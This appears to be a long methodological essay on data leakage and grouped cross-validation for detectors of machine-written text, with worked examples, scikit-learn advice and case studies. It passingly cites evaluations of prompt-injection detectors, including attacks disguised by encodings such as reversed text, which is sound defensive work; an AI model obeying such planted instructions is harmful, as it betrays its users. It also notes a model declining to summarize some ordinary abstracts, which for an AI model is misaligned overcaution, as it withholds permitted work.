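Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, debate whether to split data by record or by patient. Varoquaux writes that the error should be conditional on the patient when a model predicts a known patient's future, and averaged over patients when it diagnoses new ones. In text detection, a prompt or an author corresponds to the patient. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, a 2016 tutorial, applies the same idea to brain recordings of people looking at objects. To test whether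 a classifier can tell animate from inanimate objects, researchers should keep all recordings for an object such as "car" together in the test set and train the classifier on other objects.

One of the eight types of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy is dependence between training and test samples, which counts as leakage unless the claim is about "a distribution that has the same dependence structure". Their example is a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The claim was about new patients, but images of the same patients were in both the training and the test data. Duplicates are a separate type in the taxonomy, and a dataset of generated texts can easily have both problems.

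The mistake is common outside text detection. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that together had found errors in 329 papers, and every review reported some type of leakage. Saeb and colleagues examined 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes for new patients. In 28 of them, the researchers had split the records at random. Among the papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with random splits and 13% with splits by patient. The papers dealt with different diseases and devices, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

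Saeb and colleagues explain the gap with an example of four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed poorly predicts a fifth person's health. But if each person contributes ten records and a random split puts some in training and some in the test set, the classifier can use speed to match a test record to the same person's training records and output their diagnosis. It scores 100%, against roughly 50% when the test person is absent from training.

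Some studies have tested whether the lower score from a grouped split is more accurate than the score from a random split by comparing both with a known truth. Saeb and colleagues simulated patients using a formula much like the one for texts above, with a disease effect, an effect for each person and noise. They then tested the trained classifiers on ten more simulated people. The split by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while the random split was far too optimistic. The gap shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise.

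Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, got a similar result with simulated animal populations on 100 artificial landscapes. Random folds underestimated the error of predictions on the other 99 landscapes, and folds made of whole areas gave much closer estimates. In data on the movements of 43 real elk, a model of habitat choice looked outstanding when each animal's positions were spread across all five folds, but it did notably worse, and its results varied much more, when each animal stayed in one fold.

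Each person in the simulated clinical data has a single diagnosis, so all of a person's records share a label. The data therefore correspond to the copying classifier's groups of three with the same label, such as chunks of one document or several essays by one author who never used a model. They are good evidence that random splits inflate results for such groups, but they don't establish what happens with human–machine pairs.

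Leakage can also change which method looks best. Roberts and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among models of different complexity for simulated data on related species. With random folds, they picked the correct form in at most 18% of simulations, and their wrong choices were more often too complex than too simple. A large network can store more content than a small model, so a random split may favour RoBERTa over simpler detectors. But *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that random splitting inflated accuracy even for logistic regression, which had learned the vocabulary of the topics.

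### When a random split is appropriate

Suppose a testing company uses the same 20 essay questions every year and wants to know how well its detector will do on next year's essays. The detector can legitimately use what it has learned about how models and students word answers to those questions. Holding out whole questions would test it on new questions, which it will never face, and would probably understate its accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan's exception applies here because next year's essays will be related to the training essays in the same way the test essays are.

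Even then, a fully random split isn't quite right. The questions recur but most of the students don't, so all of a student's essays should stay in one fold. A random split also mixes past and future data. In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues point out that random splits are wrong even for predicting a known patient's future, since the model trains on later records and is tested on earlier ones. For the exam, it's better to train on past years and test on the most recent one, which may also include essays from newer generators. The company would then have to describe the result as accuracy on those 20 questions. An instructor who sets a new question each term couldn't rely on that figure.

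### The objection that grouped folds are too pessimistic

Little objects that splitting by person can create a mismatch between training and test data. Suppose records cluster by person but are otherwise independent draws from one mixture. A random split then gives training and test data the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires. Holding out a whole person removes one cluster from training and tests the model on it. The model may do badly because part of the pattern is missing from its training data. With few people, the estimate will also vary a lot from fold to fold.

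A random split is appropriate if future records come from the same clusters, as they do in the exam with fixed questions. If each new record comes from a new person, that person's cluster will be missing from the training data in real use too, so the test should include that mismatch. Saeb and colleagues reply that a random split on a small dataset would let a classifier seem to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. I think they are right about diagnosing new patients.

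Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out whole groups can remove an entire kind of data from training. If a dataset has 20 prompts and only one asks for a poem, holding out that prompt leaves no poetry in training. That fold then tests a detector trained without poems, although the finished detector will be trained on some. In their simulation with related species, using five blocked folds overestimated the true error, but using ten did not. They advise making the blocks no larger than necessary, training on as much of the data as possible, and spreading the different kinds of data evenly over the folds. When Saeb and colleagues' activity data included only two people, part of the 27% error came from training on just one.

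Using more folds usually makes the estimate less pessimistic, because each detector trains on more sources. With a random split, however, more folds also raise the chance that a test text shares a source with a training text, so they don't fix the leak.

Little proposes running both kinds of split and investigating any difference. In text detection, Voznyuk and Grabovoy use both a random split and one that keeps near-duplicate texts on the same side. The results sometimes agree, as in *A High-Density EEG Dataset for Stimulus-Driven Auditory Attention* (2026), which reports decoding accuracies of 68.4% with a random split and 68.2% and 68.3% with two grouped ones. Sharing sounds between training and test made almost no difference there. In a text dataset with several kinds of group, equal averages are weaker evidence that sharing sources has no effect, since gains from texts from the same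 source with the same label can offset losses from those with the opposite label. Reporting accuracy separately for single-label and mixed groups would reveal this.

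## How to run cross-validation grouped by source

A grouped split takes only a few more lines of code than a random one. The harder parts are deciding which texts belong together and keeping them together through every later stage. With five folds, the whole procedure is:

1. Give every text a group identifier before cutting, paraphrasing or otherwise altering any text.
2. Assign whole groups to five folds, keeping the folds' sizes and their mix of human and machine text as even as possible.
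3. Set one fold aside. Divide the groups in the other four into training and validation data, load a fresh copy of the pretrained model, fine-tune it, and score the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat step 3 for the other four folds, then compute the error rates from the out-of-fold scores.
5. Fine-tune a final detector on all the texts, again starting from the pretrained model.

The identifiers come first because later steps may split or copy the texts. A developer might cut a 1,500-word essay into five chunks to fit RoBERTa's limit, or add copies with typos to make the detector more robust. Every chunk and copy must keep the essay's identifier, or the software will treat them as unrelated texts. In *CHiPS*, a study of who wrote which Romanian literary texts, Avram and Ţurcaş (2026) had 400 files from 392 works because some long works came in several parts. They stripped the part number from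 each filename and kept all the parts of a work on the same side of the split. They also averaged the scores of a work's parts before naming an author, so each work counted once in the results.

Each fold needs a fresh copy of the model because the detector that scores fold 1 has already been trained on fold 2. Anything else built from the texts, such as a vocabulary list, should also come from the training data alone.

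Pooling the out-of-fold scores in step 4 mixes scores from five detectors. This isn't a problem for accuracy at a fixed cut-off, since the pooled accuracy is the average of the fold accuracies weighted by fold size. But it can distort AUROC, because pooled AUROC compares scores across folds. If one detector scores everything slightly higher, a human text from its fold can outrank a machine text from another fold, even when each detector ranks its own fold perfectly. It's safer to compute AUROC within each fold and average the results.

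The final detector trains on every text, which leaves none to test it on, so the out-of-fold results serve as the estimate of its performance. This estimate is probably a little pessimistic, because each fold's detector trained on at most four-fifths of the data. The final run also has no validation set to show when to stop training. One solution is to train for the number of epochs that was typically best in the five folds.

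### Grouping the validation data

A developer who groups the five folds by source can still make a mistake in step 3 by drawing the validation texts at random from the remaining four. Texts from the same source then end up in both the training and validation data. This doesn't inflate the reported accuracy, because the fold that was set aside still shares no sources with the other four. But it makes the detector worse, because early stopping and any threshold chosen on those validation texts become unreliable, and the developer may also pick the wrong settings.

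It is easy to forget to group the inner split of the training data, even in a careful evaluation. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a language model. In each fold, 15% of the training rows are reserved for early stopping and choosing a threshold. The paper describes balancing the labels in this inner split but not grouping it, although one of its two sets of outer folds is grouped.

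When there are few sources, a developer can also cross-validate the inner split, which is called nested cross-validation. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) uses it to classify small programs from seven benchmark suites. Each of the seven outer folds holds out one suite. Within each outer fold, six inner folds hold out the remaining suites in turn to choose the settings.

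That study also gives an idea of what happens when the score that selects a model doubles as its test score. In an ordinary stratified version of the nested procedure, the highest test accuracy for one of the two sets of labels was 92.06%. When the researchers counted the best model's validation accuracy as the test result, the maximum rose to 95.04%. They put this down to related programs appearing in both training and test data. But neither figure comes from a grouped split, so a likelier cause is that they chose the model on the same programs they scored it on. (The inner folds were also smaller, and accuracies vary more in small folds, which pushes up the maximum.)

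Nested cross-validation takes a lot of compute for a model like RoBERTa. Comparing six settings with five outer and four inner folds requires 120 training runs, but only 30 if each outer fold uses a single grouped validation set.

### The scikit-learn splitters

The Python library scikit-learn has functions for grouped splits, but the developer has to choose them explicitly. According to scikit-learn's guide *Cross-validation*, the usual helper for making a single split, `train_test_split`, can't account for groups. The usual helper for cross-validation, `cross_val_score`, makes ungrouped folds if given only a number of folds.

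`GroupKFold` takes a list of group identifiers and keeps each group in one fold. By default, it roughly balances the number of texts across folds. With shuffling, which was added in version 1.6 according to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* page, it balances the number of groups instead, regardless of their size. This makes little difference when every group has three texts, but the folds can be very uneven when some groups have two texts and others have two thousand.

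`StratifiedGroupKFold` also tries to give every fold the same mix of labels. It starts with the groups whose label counts are most uneven and puts each one in the fold where it best balances the labels overall. Because it places groups one at a time, it can miss a perfectly balanced split. The guide therefore recommends plain `GroupKFold` when the groups have similar mixes, such as when every source has one human text and two machine texts. The stratified version is more useful when some sources have only human text and others have mostly machine text.

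Balancing the labels makes the folds more alike, which, according to the guide, can artificially shrink the spread of their results. Close agreement among five balanced folds is therefore weak evidence that the accuracy figure is precise.

`LeaveOneGroupOut` holds out one group at a time. Thousands of prompts would require thousands of fine-tuning runs, so it suits data with a few large groups, such as topics. scikit-learn's *LeaveOneGroupOut* page also suggests grouping by year of collection. For a single split into training and test data, `GroupShuffleSplit` draws whole groups at random.

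### Choosing what to group by

The property that defines a group, or key, should match what will be new about the texts the detector will meet. The key is the prompt for the instructor who sets a new question each term, and the author for the testing company with 20 fixed questions. If a dataset contains rewrites of human documents, a developer should at least keep each original and its rewrites in the same group. Topic is a broader key than prompt. "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" and "Should drivers pay to enter cities?" are different prompts, but their answers will share a lot of vocabulary, so a detector meant for new subjects shouldn't be trained on answers to one and tested on answers to the other.

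A grouping key can be too narrow to prevent a leak. *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) trained classifiers to identify relations between people and places in newspaper articles. Switching from random folds to folds grouped by document lowered the scores by 15 to 37 percentage points. Logistic regression lost the least, and a tree-based model that can memorise more detail lost the most. The researchers explain that the same people and places recur across documents in a newspaper. Even with grouping by document, a person named in two documents can still appear in both training and test data. The large drop suggests that grouping by document was worthwhile, but limiting that overlap would require a broader key, such as the newspaper.

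Grouping by author requires deciding which author each machine text belongs to. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared how people's writing and model output change over the years. They collected 6,086 documents by 412 researchers, Reddit users and journalists, and had language models write a counterpart to each document, matched in topic and length. They classified each author's whole sequence of documents at once, using 20 measures of how irregularly features such as sentence length and sentiment changed from year to year. In five-fold cross-validation with `GroupKFold`, they gave each machine-written sequence the identifier of the human author it was based on, so a person's sequence and its counterparts were always in the same fold.

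The classifier's accuracy was 94% and its AUROC was 0.98. There were three machine sequences for every human one, so always answering "machine" would have been 75% accurate. The classifier recognised 81% of the human sequences, so it mistook about one author in five for a machine. These results are for years of writing by new authors, and they don't measure how well anyone could classify a single document.

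If Cao and colleagues had listed the generator as the author of each machine sequence, they would have had 412 human groups and three machine groups, and a person's sequence could have been in a different fold from its machine counterparts. Testing a detector on new generators requires a separate experiment that holds out those generators.

Sometimes the obvious grouping key can't be used because it is also the label. Avram and Ţurcaş couldn't hold out whole authors because their classifier can only identify authors it was trained on, so they grouped texts by the work they came from.

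### Merging overlapping keys

Texts can be related in more than one way, and a single column of identifiers often misses some of the links. Take six essays:

| Text | Label | Prompt | Other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Should cities ban cars from their centres? | None |
| 2 | Machine | Should cities ban cars from their centres? | Near-duplicate of 5 |
| 3 | Human | Should schools require uniforms? | Same student as 6 |
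| 4 | Machine | Should schools require uniforms? | None |
| 5 | Machine | Should city centres be car-free? | Near-duplicate of 2 |
| 6 | Human | Is homework useful? | Same student as 3 |

Grouping by prompt gives four groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Text 5 could then be in the test data while text 2, which is almost the same essay, is in the training data. To prevent this, the developer starts with each text in its own group and, for each link, merges the groups that contain the two linked texts. Shared prompts link 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The near-duplicate link joins 2 to 5, which gives {1, 2, 5}, {3, 4} and {6}.

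Texts 1 and 5 have different prompts and different wording, but they must be in the same fold because text 2 has to stay with both. If the detector also has to work for new students, texts 3 and 6 must stay together too. That leaves two groups, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, and so at most two folds.

Joining the prompt and the author into one label, such as "uniforms, student 12", makes every combination a separate group instead of merging groups that share a prompt or an author. Two students' answers to the same question can then end up on opposite sides of the split, and so can two essays by one student.

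Goehausen and Sousa merge links in this way, combining each chunk's prompt identifier with clusters of near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, they break each text into overlapping five-character strings and compare texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct strings two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. They group texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more. They estimate the similarities with MinHash, which avoids comparing every pair of texts in full and so keeps the search practical for large collections.

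The study's main results come from a split by row, and it uses grouped folds only as a check. It first used `GroupKFold`, but those folds also differed in their mix of labels, which made the effect of grouping hard to isolate. It then switched to `StratifiedGroupKFold` so that the two splits would differ only in the grouping. `StratifiedGroupKFold` is also the better choice for anyone else who wants to measure that effect.

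Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their search misses heavy paraphrases and translations. This is a serious limitation for machine-text detectors, because a generator's rewrite of a student's essay is a heavy paraphrase. A similarity search can add links missing from the records, but it can't replace a record of which document or prompt each text came from.

Near-duplicates alone can greatly inflate a cross-validation score. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe to tell two language models apart by their internal activations. In a control test, the models differed only in which random part of an unrelated dataset they had trained on, so the probe should have found little difference, but its AUROC was close to 1. Some of the activation records were exact copies of each other, and random folds had put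 the copies on both sides of the split. Using `GroupKFold` with one identifier per cluster of duplicates eliminated the problem.

Combining public collections makes such overlaps likely. Avram and Ţurcaş found 385 matches between their main collection and a larger one of Romanian stories. The larger collection also contained duplicates, truncated texts, and texts that shared an author and title with a work in the main collection but differed substantially in content. Identifiers based on names can therefore miss some links and create false ones.

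When the test data are fixed in advance, as with a public benchmark, a developer can delete related training texts instead of regrouping everything. This leaves the test set unchanged, so results on it can still be compared with other people's. When Shen and colleagues pooled several benchmarks, they removed every training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. This check catches copied passages, but it would miss most pairs of independently worded answers to the same prompt, because they would rarely share a run that long.

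### Very large groups and too few groups

Merging groups can leave too few to split into folds. Suppose each student answers two of 20 questions, and the developer links essays that share a student or a question. Nineteen students could be enough to connect all 20 questions, and with several hundred students, every essay would almost certainly end up in one group.

If only the questions or only the students will be new in actual use, the developer can group by that one. If both will be new, the developer can divide the questions into five sets and the students into five sets, then hold out one set of each. The detector trains on the essays where neither the question nor the student is held out, and the developer tests it on the essays where both are. Each of the 25 combinations uses about 64% of the essays for training and 4% for testing, and discards the other 32%.

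A group can also be large because one source contributed most of the texts. According to scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* page, a few very large groups can make it impossible to balance the labels. They also make the average hard to interpret. Suppose one prompt supplies 6,000 of 10,000 texts and has a fold to itself, and the other four folds have 1,000 texts each. If the detector's accuracy is 98% on the big fold and 90% on the others, the pooled accuracy is 94.8%, while the plain average of the five folds is 91.6%. The pooled figure mostly reflects one prompt, so an instructor with a new question would learn more from an average that gives every prompt equal weight. The developer could also cap the number of texts per prompt, which would also keep the big fold's detector from training on much less data than the others.

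Having too few groups is a harder problem, because changing the split can't create new sources. There must be at least as many groups as folds, and each label needs enough groups too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) studied 1,882 Russian documents in which the human text formed 124 clusters but the machine text formed only four, one for each generation method. With five folds, at least one would have no machine text. In 5 of the paper's 18 grouped splits, the held-out texts all had the same label, so AUROC was undefined. The imbalance also ruled out a planned cluster-level control analysis, and adding documents from the same four clusters wouldn't have fixed either problem.

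Even when every fold has both labels, a result from seven or eight groups depends heavily on which sources happened to be in the dataset, no matter how many texts each source contributed. With so few groups, reporting the accuracy for each one is more informative than reporting an average.

### A grouped study of Japanese grant abstracts

Koshiba and Ida-Kimura describe the whole procedure more clearly than most published studies of detectors. They wanted to know how many abstracts of publicly funded research projects in Japan were AI-generated. The abstracts came from a funding category that supports about 12,000 small projects a year in nearly all fields.

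The human texts were 49,683 abstracts from fiscal 2018 to 2021. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized the abstracts in bullet points, and two smaller models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B, each expanded the summaries into new abstracts, with the originals' length as the target. Claude declined to summarize about 200 abstracts on subjects such as viruses. That left 49,481 abstracts with two machine versions each, or 98,962 machine texts.

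Koshiba and Ida-Kimura then fine-tuned a Japanese version of BERT, the model that RoBERTa is based on. They used stratified grouped cross-validation with five folds and the project's identifier as the key, so that an original and its two regenerated versions always shared a fold. Training started again from the pretrained model for each fold. The out-of-fold results were:

| | Classified as machine text | Classified as human text | Total |
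|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 278 | 49,405 | 49,683 |
| Machine texts | 98,813 | 149 | 98,962 |

The pooled accuracy is 99.71%, with an FPR of 0.56% and a TPR of 99.85%. (The paper also prints a mean fold accuracy of 0.9903, but this must be an error, since the five folds range from 0.9965 to 0.9975.)

Koshiba and Ida-Kimura say that a random split could have overstated the performance, but they report no random-split result, so their study doesn't show how much the grouping mattered. It's even uncertain whether a random split would have raised or lowered the score. Each project has one human and two machine texts, so a detector would do worse if it copied the labels of sibling texts but better if it compared their wording. Grouping by identifier may also be slightly too narrow. Grants in this category can last as little as three years, so someone funded in 2018 could have started a second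 project on the same subject in 2021, and the two abstracts would have different identifiers.

They then trained a final classifier on all 148,645 texts and ran it on abstracts from fiscal 2022 to 2026. For comparison, they used a method based only on word frequencies. It estimates how often each word appears in human and in machine sentences, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits an abstract. In the table, an abstract counts as flagged by this method if its estimated machine share is at least half.

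| Fiscal year | Abstracts | Flagged by BERT | Flagged by word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,747 | 0.7% | 13.7% |
| 2023 | 11,745 | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| 2024 | 12,258 | 1.1% | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 12,447 | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| 2026 | 12,101 | 19.2% | 37.3% |

The 2022 row tests the cross-validation on new projects from a later year. Researchers wrote those abstracts by about April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so nearly all of the flags should be false positives. BERT flagged 92 abstracts, or 0.72%, compared with a cross-validation estimate of 0.56%. The word-frequency method flagged 13.7%, compared with a false-positive rate of about 11% in grouped cross-validation, which can be derived from the paper's recall figures. Both grouped estimates were close but somewhat too low.

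The two methods' estimates of the 2026 level differ by a factor of almost two. Much of that difference comes from the word-frequency method's false positives. The estimated increases since 2022 are closer, at 18.5 and 23.6 percentage points, and both methods show most of the rise in the last year.

The TPR has no similar check. The 99.85% applies to unedited abstracts that Qwen3 and Swallow wrote from bullet points. Applicants in 2026 could have used other models or revised the output, and the classifier may miss more of those texts, so 19.2% could well be too low. BERT's flag rate also varied by field, from 12.5% in mathematics and the physical sciences to 24.8% in informatics. This may be partly because the classifier recognises machine text more easily in some fields than in others.

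## Experiments that hold out sources, topics and generators

In a grouped split, every test text comes from a new source, but its domain and generator usually also appear in the training data. An instructor may ask a new question on a subject missing from that data, and students may answer it with a model released last month, so all three change at once. When an experiment changes several of these together, the result doesn't show which change lowered the detector's accuracy.

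### The same detectors under random and grouped splits

Few studies of machine-text detectors test the same detector under both kinds of split, so we have little direct evidence of how much the choice matters. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one comparison. It uses 16,000 texts from four domains (arXiv papers, essays, news and creative writing). Each is labeled as human text, human text polished by a model, machine text, or machine text "humanized" by a person or an editing tool. There are 4,000 human originals, so each group has four texts on average.

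The default split puts a random 70% of the texts in training. With four versions of each base text, a test text has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of having at least one of the other three in training. A stricter split keeps all versions of a base text on the same side. A third experiment used three domains for training and the fourth for testing.

Li and colleagues computed TPR at 1% FPR separately for each of the four labels. For each label, they set a threshold that 1% of the texts with the other three labels exceed, and measured the share of texts with that label that score above it. The table shows this share averaged over the four labels, and the last column also averages it over the four held-out domains.

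| Detector | Random split | Grouped by base text | Domain held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 75.4% | 78.6% | not tested |
| CoCo | 79.7% | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| LF-Motifs | 77.2% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| RACE | 83.1% | 81.9% | 52.8% |

CoCo tracks which people and things recur from sentence to sentence. LF-Motifs counts patterns in how clauses relate to each other. RACE, which Li and colleagues propose, builds a graph of those relations on top of RoBERTa.

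Grouping lowered three of the scores and raised RoBERTa's. Either could happen in theory, because nearly all siblings in this dataset have different labels. A detector that gave a text the same label as its siblings would do worse under the random split, and one that compared their wording would do better. But RoBERTa's AUROC also rose from 92.2% to 98.4%, a large enough change to suggest that its random-split run went badly. Li and colleagues report repeated runs only for RACE under the random split, where the average TPR had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

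They conclude that their main finding holds under the stricter grouped split, and RACE does keep the highest average TPR. But its lead over plain RoBERTa shrinks from 7.7 points to 3.4. By AUROC, RACE falls from second of these four detectors under the random split to last under the grouped split, while RoBERTa rises from last to first. The averages also hide some large changes for single labels. CoCo's TPR on machine text falls from 64% to 44%, for example, while its TPR on polished text rises slightly.

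The last column separates the effect of a new source from that of a new domain. RACE lost about one point on a new source and another 29 on a new domain. For CoCo the losses were 8 and 33 points, and for LF-Motifs 14 and 19. The detectors had 10,800 training texts with a domain held out and 11,200 otherwise, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop. Creative writing was the hardest domain when held out, and all three detectors averaged about 31% on it.

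### Holding out whole topics

*AI Generated Text Detection* combined HC3 with DAIGT v2, a collection of essays on subjects such as driverless cars and distance learning. A random split gave suspiciously good results, so the researchers split the data by topic instead. They trained on five of the 20 topics (85,897 texts), validated on eight and tested on seven (13,311 texts). They compared logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies, a recurrent network (BiLSTM) and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

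| Detector | Accuracy | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| BiLSTM | 88.9% | 8.6% | 17.9% |
| DistilBERT | 88.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

Human texts made up 73% of the test, so a detector that labeled every text human would have had an accuracy within ten percentage points of logistic regression's. DistilBERT and the BiLSTM had nearly the same accuracy, but DistilBERT wrongly flagged 1,311 of the 9,717 human texts as machine-written, while the BiLSTM flagged 839.

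Logistic regression was 99.22% accurate on its training texts, 16 percentage points more than on its test texts. Classifiers with tens of thousands of word features usually do better on the texts they were fitted to, however the data are split, so this gap doesn't measure leakage. The size of the leak is unknown because the study doesn't report test accuracy under a random split for comparison.

DistilBERT's accuracy was about 95.3% on the eight validation topics and 88.1% on the seven test topics, although neither set appeared in training. The researchers used the validation topics to choose the model, but a choice among a few settings and three epochs is unlikely to account for the seven-point gap. Some new topics are probably harder than others, in which case the average over seven topics only roughly predicts accuracy on another.

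Studies of other kinds of classifier, which people often cite as evidence for grouping by source, need careful reading. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a model to recognise prompt injections. Under a random split, it classified every test prompt correctly, but Akhi had built the prompts from templates, and 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% in a second test, where the documents and attack wording were new and three types of attack were missing from training. The model still caught every attack of the two main types it had trained on, despite the new wording, but it caught only 18% of the attacks disguised by encodings such as reversed text, a type missing from training. Most of the drop therefore came from new kinds of attack, which resemble a new domain more than a new source.

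In the other study, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, duplicate records had leaked across folds. After the researcher grouped the duplicates, the control probe still had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 for all five model architectures, although the comparison was meant to be uninformative. The leak therefore explains almost none of the score. The researcher attributes the score to a recognisable trace that fine-tuning leaves in a model regardless of the training data. When the researcher grouped the main probe's records by question, its AUROC fell by at most 0.019.

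### Plain RoBERTa against specialized detectors

Researchers who publish a new benchmark often publish a specialized detector with it. Shen and colleagues compared such detectors with an ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training texts. They used four benchmarks:

- the IntelLabs collection of peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, with machine reviews from five generators;
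- MAGE, which has about 437,000 texts from ten domains and 27 generators;
- FAID, which has student theses and paper abstracts with three labels (human, machine and collaborative);
- MIRAGE, which has five domains and 17 generators but only 1,000 training texts.

The peer reviews come in groups because a paper has several human and machine reviews. The benchmark's splits share no papers, and Shen and colleagues also grouped their validation data by paper. The table compares RoBERTa with the strongest rival on each benchmark.

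| Benchmark | Measure | Specialized or rival detector | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews by GPT-4o | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 63.5% (Anchor) | 100.0% |
| MAGE | Average recall on the two labels | 90.5% (Longformer) | 89.2% |
| FAID | Three-way accuracy | 95.6% (FAID) | 93.7% |
| MIRAGE | AUROC | 0.934 (DetectAnyLLM) | 0.963 |

RoBERTa was well ahead on the peer reviews, ahead by a smaller margin on MIRAGE, and a point or two behind on the other two. The comparison with Anchor somewhat favoured RoBERTa, since Anchor has no trainable weights and learns only a threshold for each generator. On MAGE the comparison favoured Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens, eight times as many as RoBERTa. When GPT-3.5 had paraphrased all the test texts, RoBERTa was slightly ahead, with 68.6% against 66.9%.

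On peer reviews of papers held out of its training, RoBERTa's TPR at 1% FPR was 99.9%, so a random split could have raised it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Within one narrow domain, a large model can evidently learn to tell human from machine text so well that new sources make no practical difference.

### A new domain

MAGE lets researchers change the domain while keeping the generators the same. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on nine of the ten domains and tested it on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn.

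| Held-out domain | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit opinions (CMV) | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Scientific writing (SciGen) | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Encyclopedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.975 | 69.2% |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 0.957 | 66.2% |
| News (TLDR) | 0.933 | 62.6% |
| Commonsense completions (HellaSwag) | 0.930 | 60.2% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.971 | 55.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 50.8% |
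| Short stories (ROCStories) | 0.865 | 37.4% |
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| Average | 0.934 | 58.8% |

On MAGE's standard split, where all ten domains appear in training, the AUROC was 0.982 and the TPR was 80.1%. Testing on a new domain therefore lowered AUROC by about five points and TPR by 21 points. Holding out a domain also holds out its sources. If the standard split puts texts from the same source in both the training and test sets, part of the drop comes from the new sources.

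The two measures sometimes rank the difficulty of domains differently. WritingPrompts has a higher AUROC than scientific writing but a TPR 17 points lower. AUROC averages over all pairs of texts, while TPR at 1% FPR depends on the few human texts that look most machine-like. Each domain had at most 500 human test texts, so the threshold depends on about five of them, and the figures for single domains are rough.

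A bigger problem is that the detector labelled most of the human writing in unfamiliar domains as machine text, though it missed hardly any machine text there. When Shen and colleagues pooled the ten experiments, with 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts, 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) scored 0.95 or higher. These made up almost all of the detector's roughly 3,100 near-certain errors.

The AUROC stayed high because the machine texts scored even closer to 1 than those human texts. A threshold far above 0.95 can still separate many of the machine texts from the human ones, but the TPR of 58.8% holds only if someone has found that threshold using human texts from the new domain. An instructor who applies the usual cut-off of 0.5 to a similar mix of new domains would flag at least six in ten human texts.

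Which domains are hard depends partly on the detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) extended MAGE to 30 generators and trained a linear classifier on 284 features, such as vocabulary richness and sentence structure. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text, averaged 0.800 when the test domain was held out of training, compared with 0.903 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same single domain. On BBC news, RoBERTa's worst domain, the score fell only from 0.945 to 0.910. It fell from 0.931 to 0.698 on ROCStories and rose slightly on scientific writing. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the classifiers tested on a held-out domain were trained on nine other domains, which gave them much more varied training text.

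### From one benchmark to another

Shen and colleagues also tested each RoBERTa model on the benchmarks it hadn't trained on, where the source, domain and generator can all differ from those in its training data. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
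| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

The detector trained on peer reviews is nearly perfect on new papers and close to guessing on MAGE. Peer reviews are easy for the other detectors too. The detector trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts caught 89% of the machine reviews, while the one trained on MAGE's far larger collection caught 53%, so the amount of training text isn't decisive. AUROC can make a weak detector look usable. The MIRAGE detector scored 0.920 on FAID, but at 1% FPR it found only one machine text in 24.

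On MAGE, the hardest target, OpenAI's old detector had an AUROC of 0.725, higher than any RoBERTa trained on the other benchmarks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the models that wrote MAGE's machine text and those of GPT-2's era, which the old detector was built to detect. This suggests that unfamiliar generators account for some of the failures on MAGE.

Training on combined benchmarks didn't reliably help. Shen and colleagues trained on a mixture of three benchmarks and tested on the fourth. Their best mixture beat the best single outside detector on peer reviews and MIRAGE, but scored lower on FAID (0.828 against 0.920) and MAGE (0.610 against 0.725).

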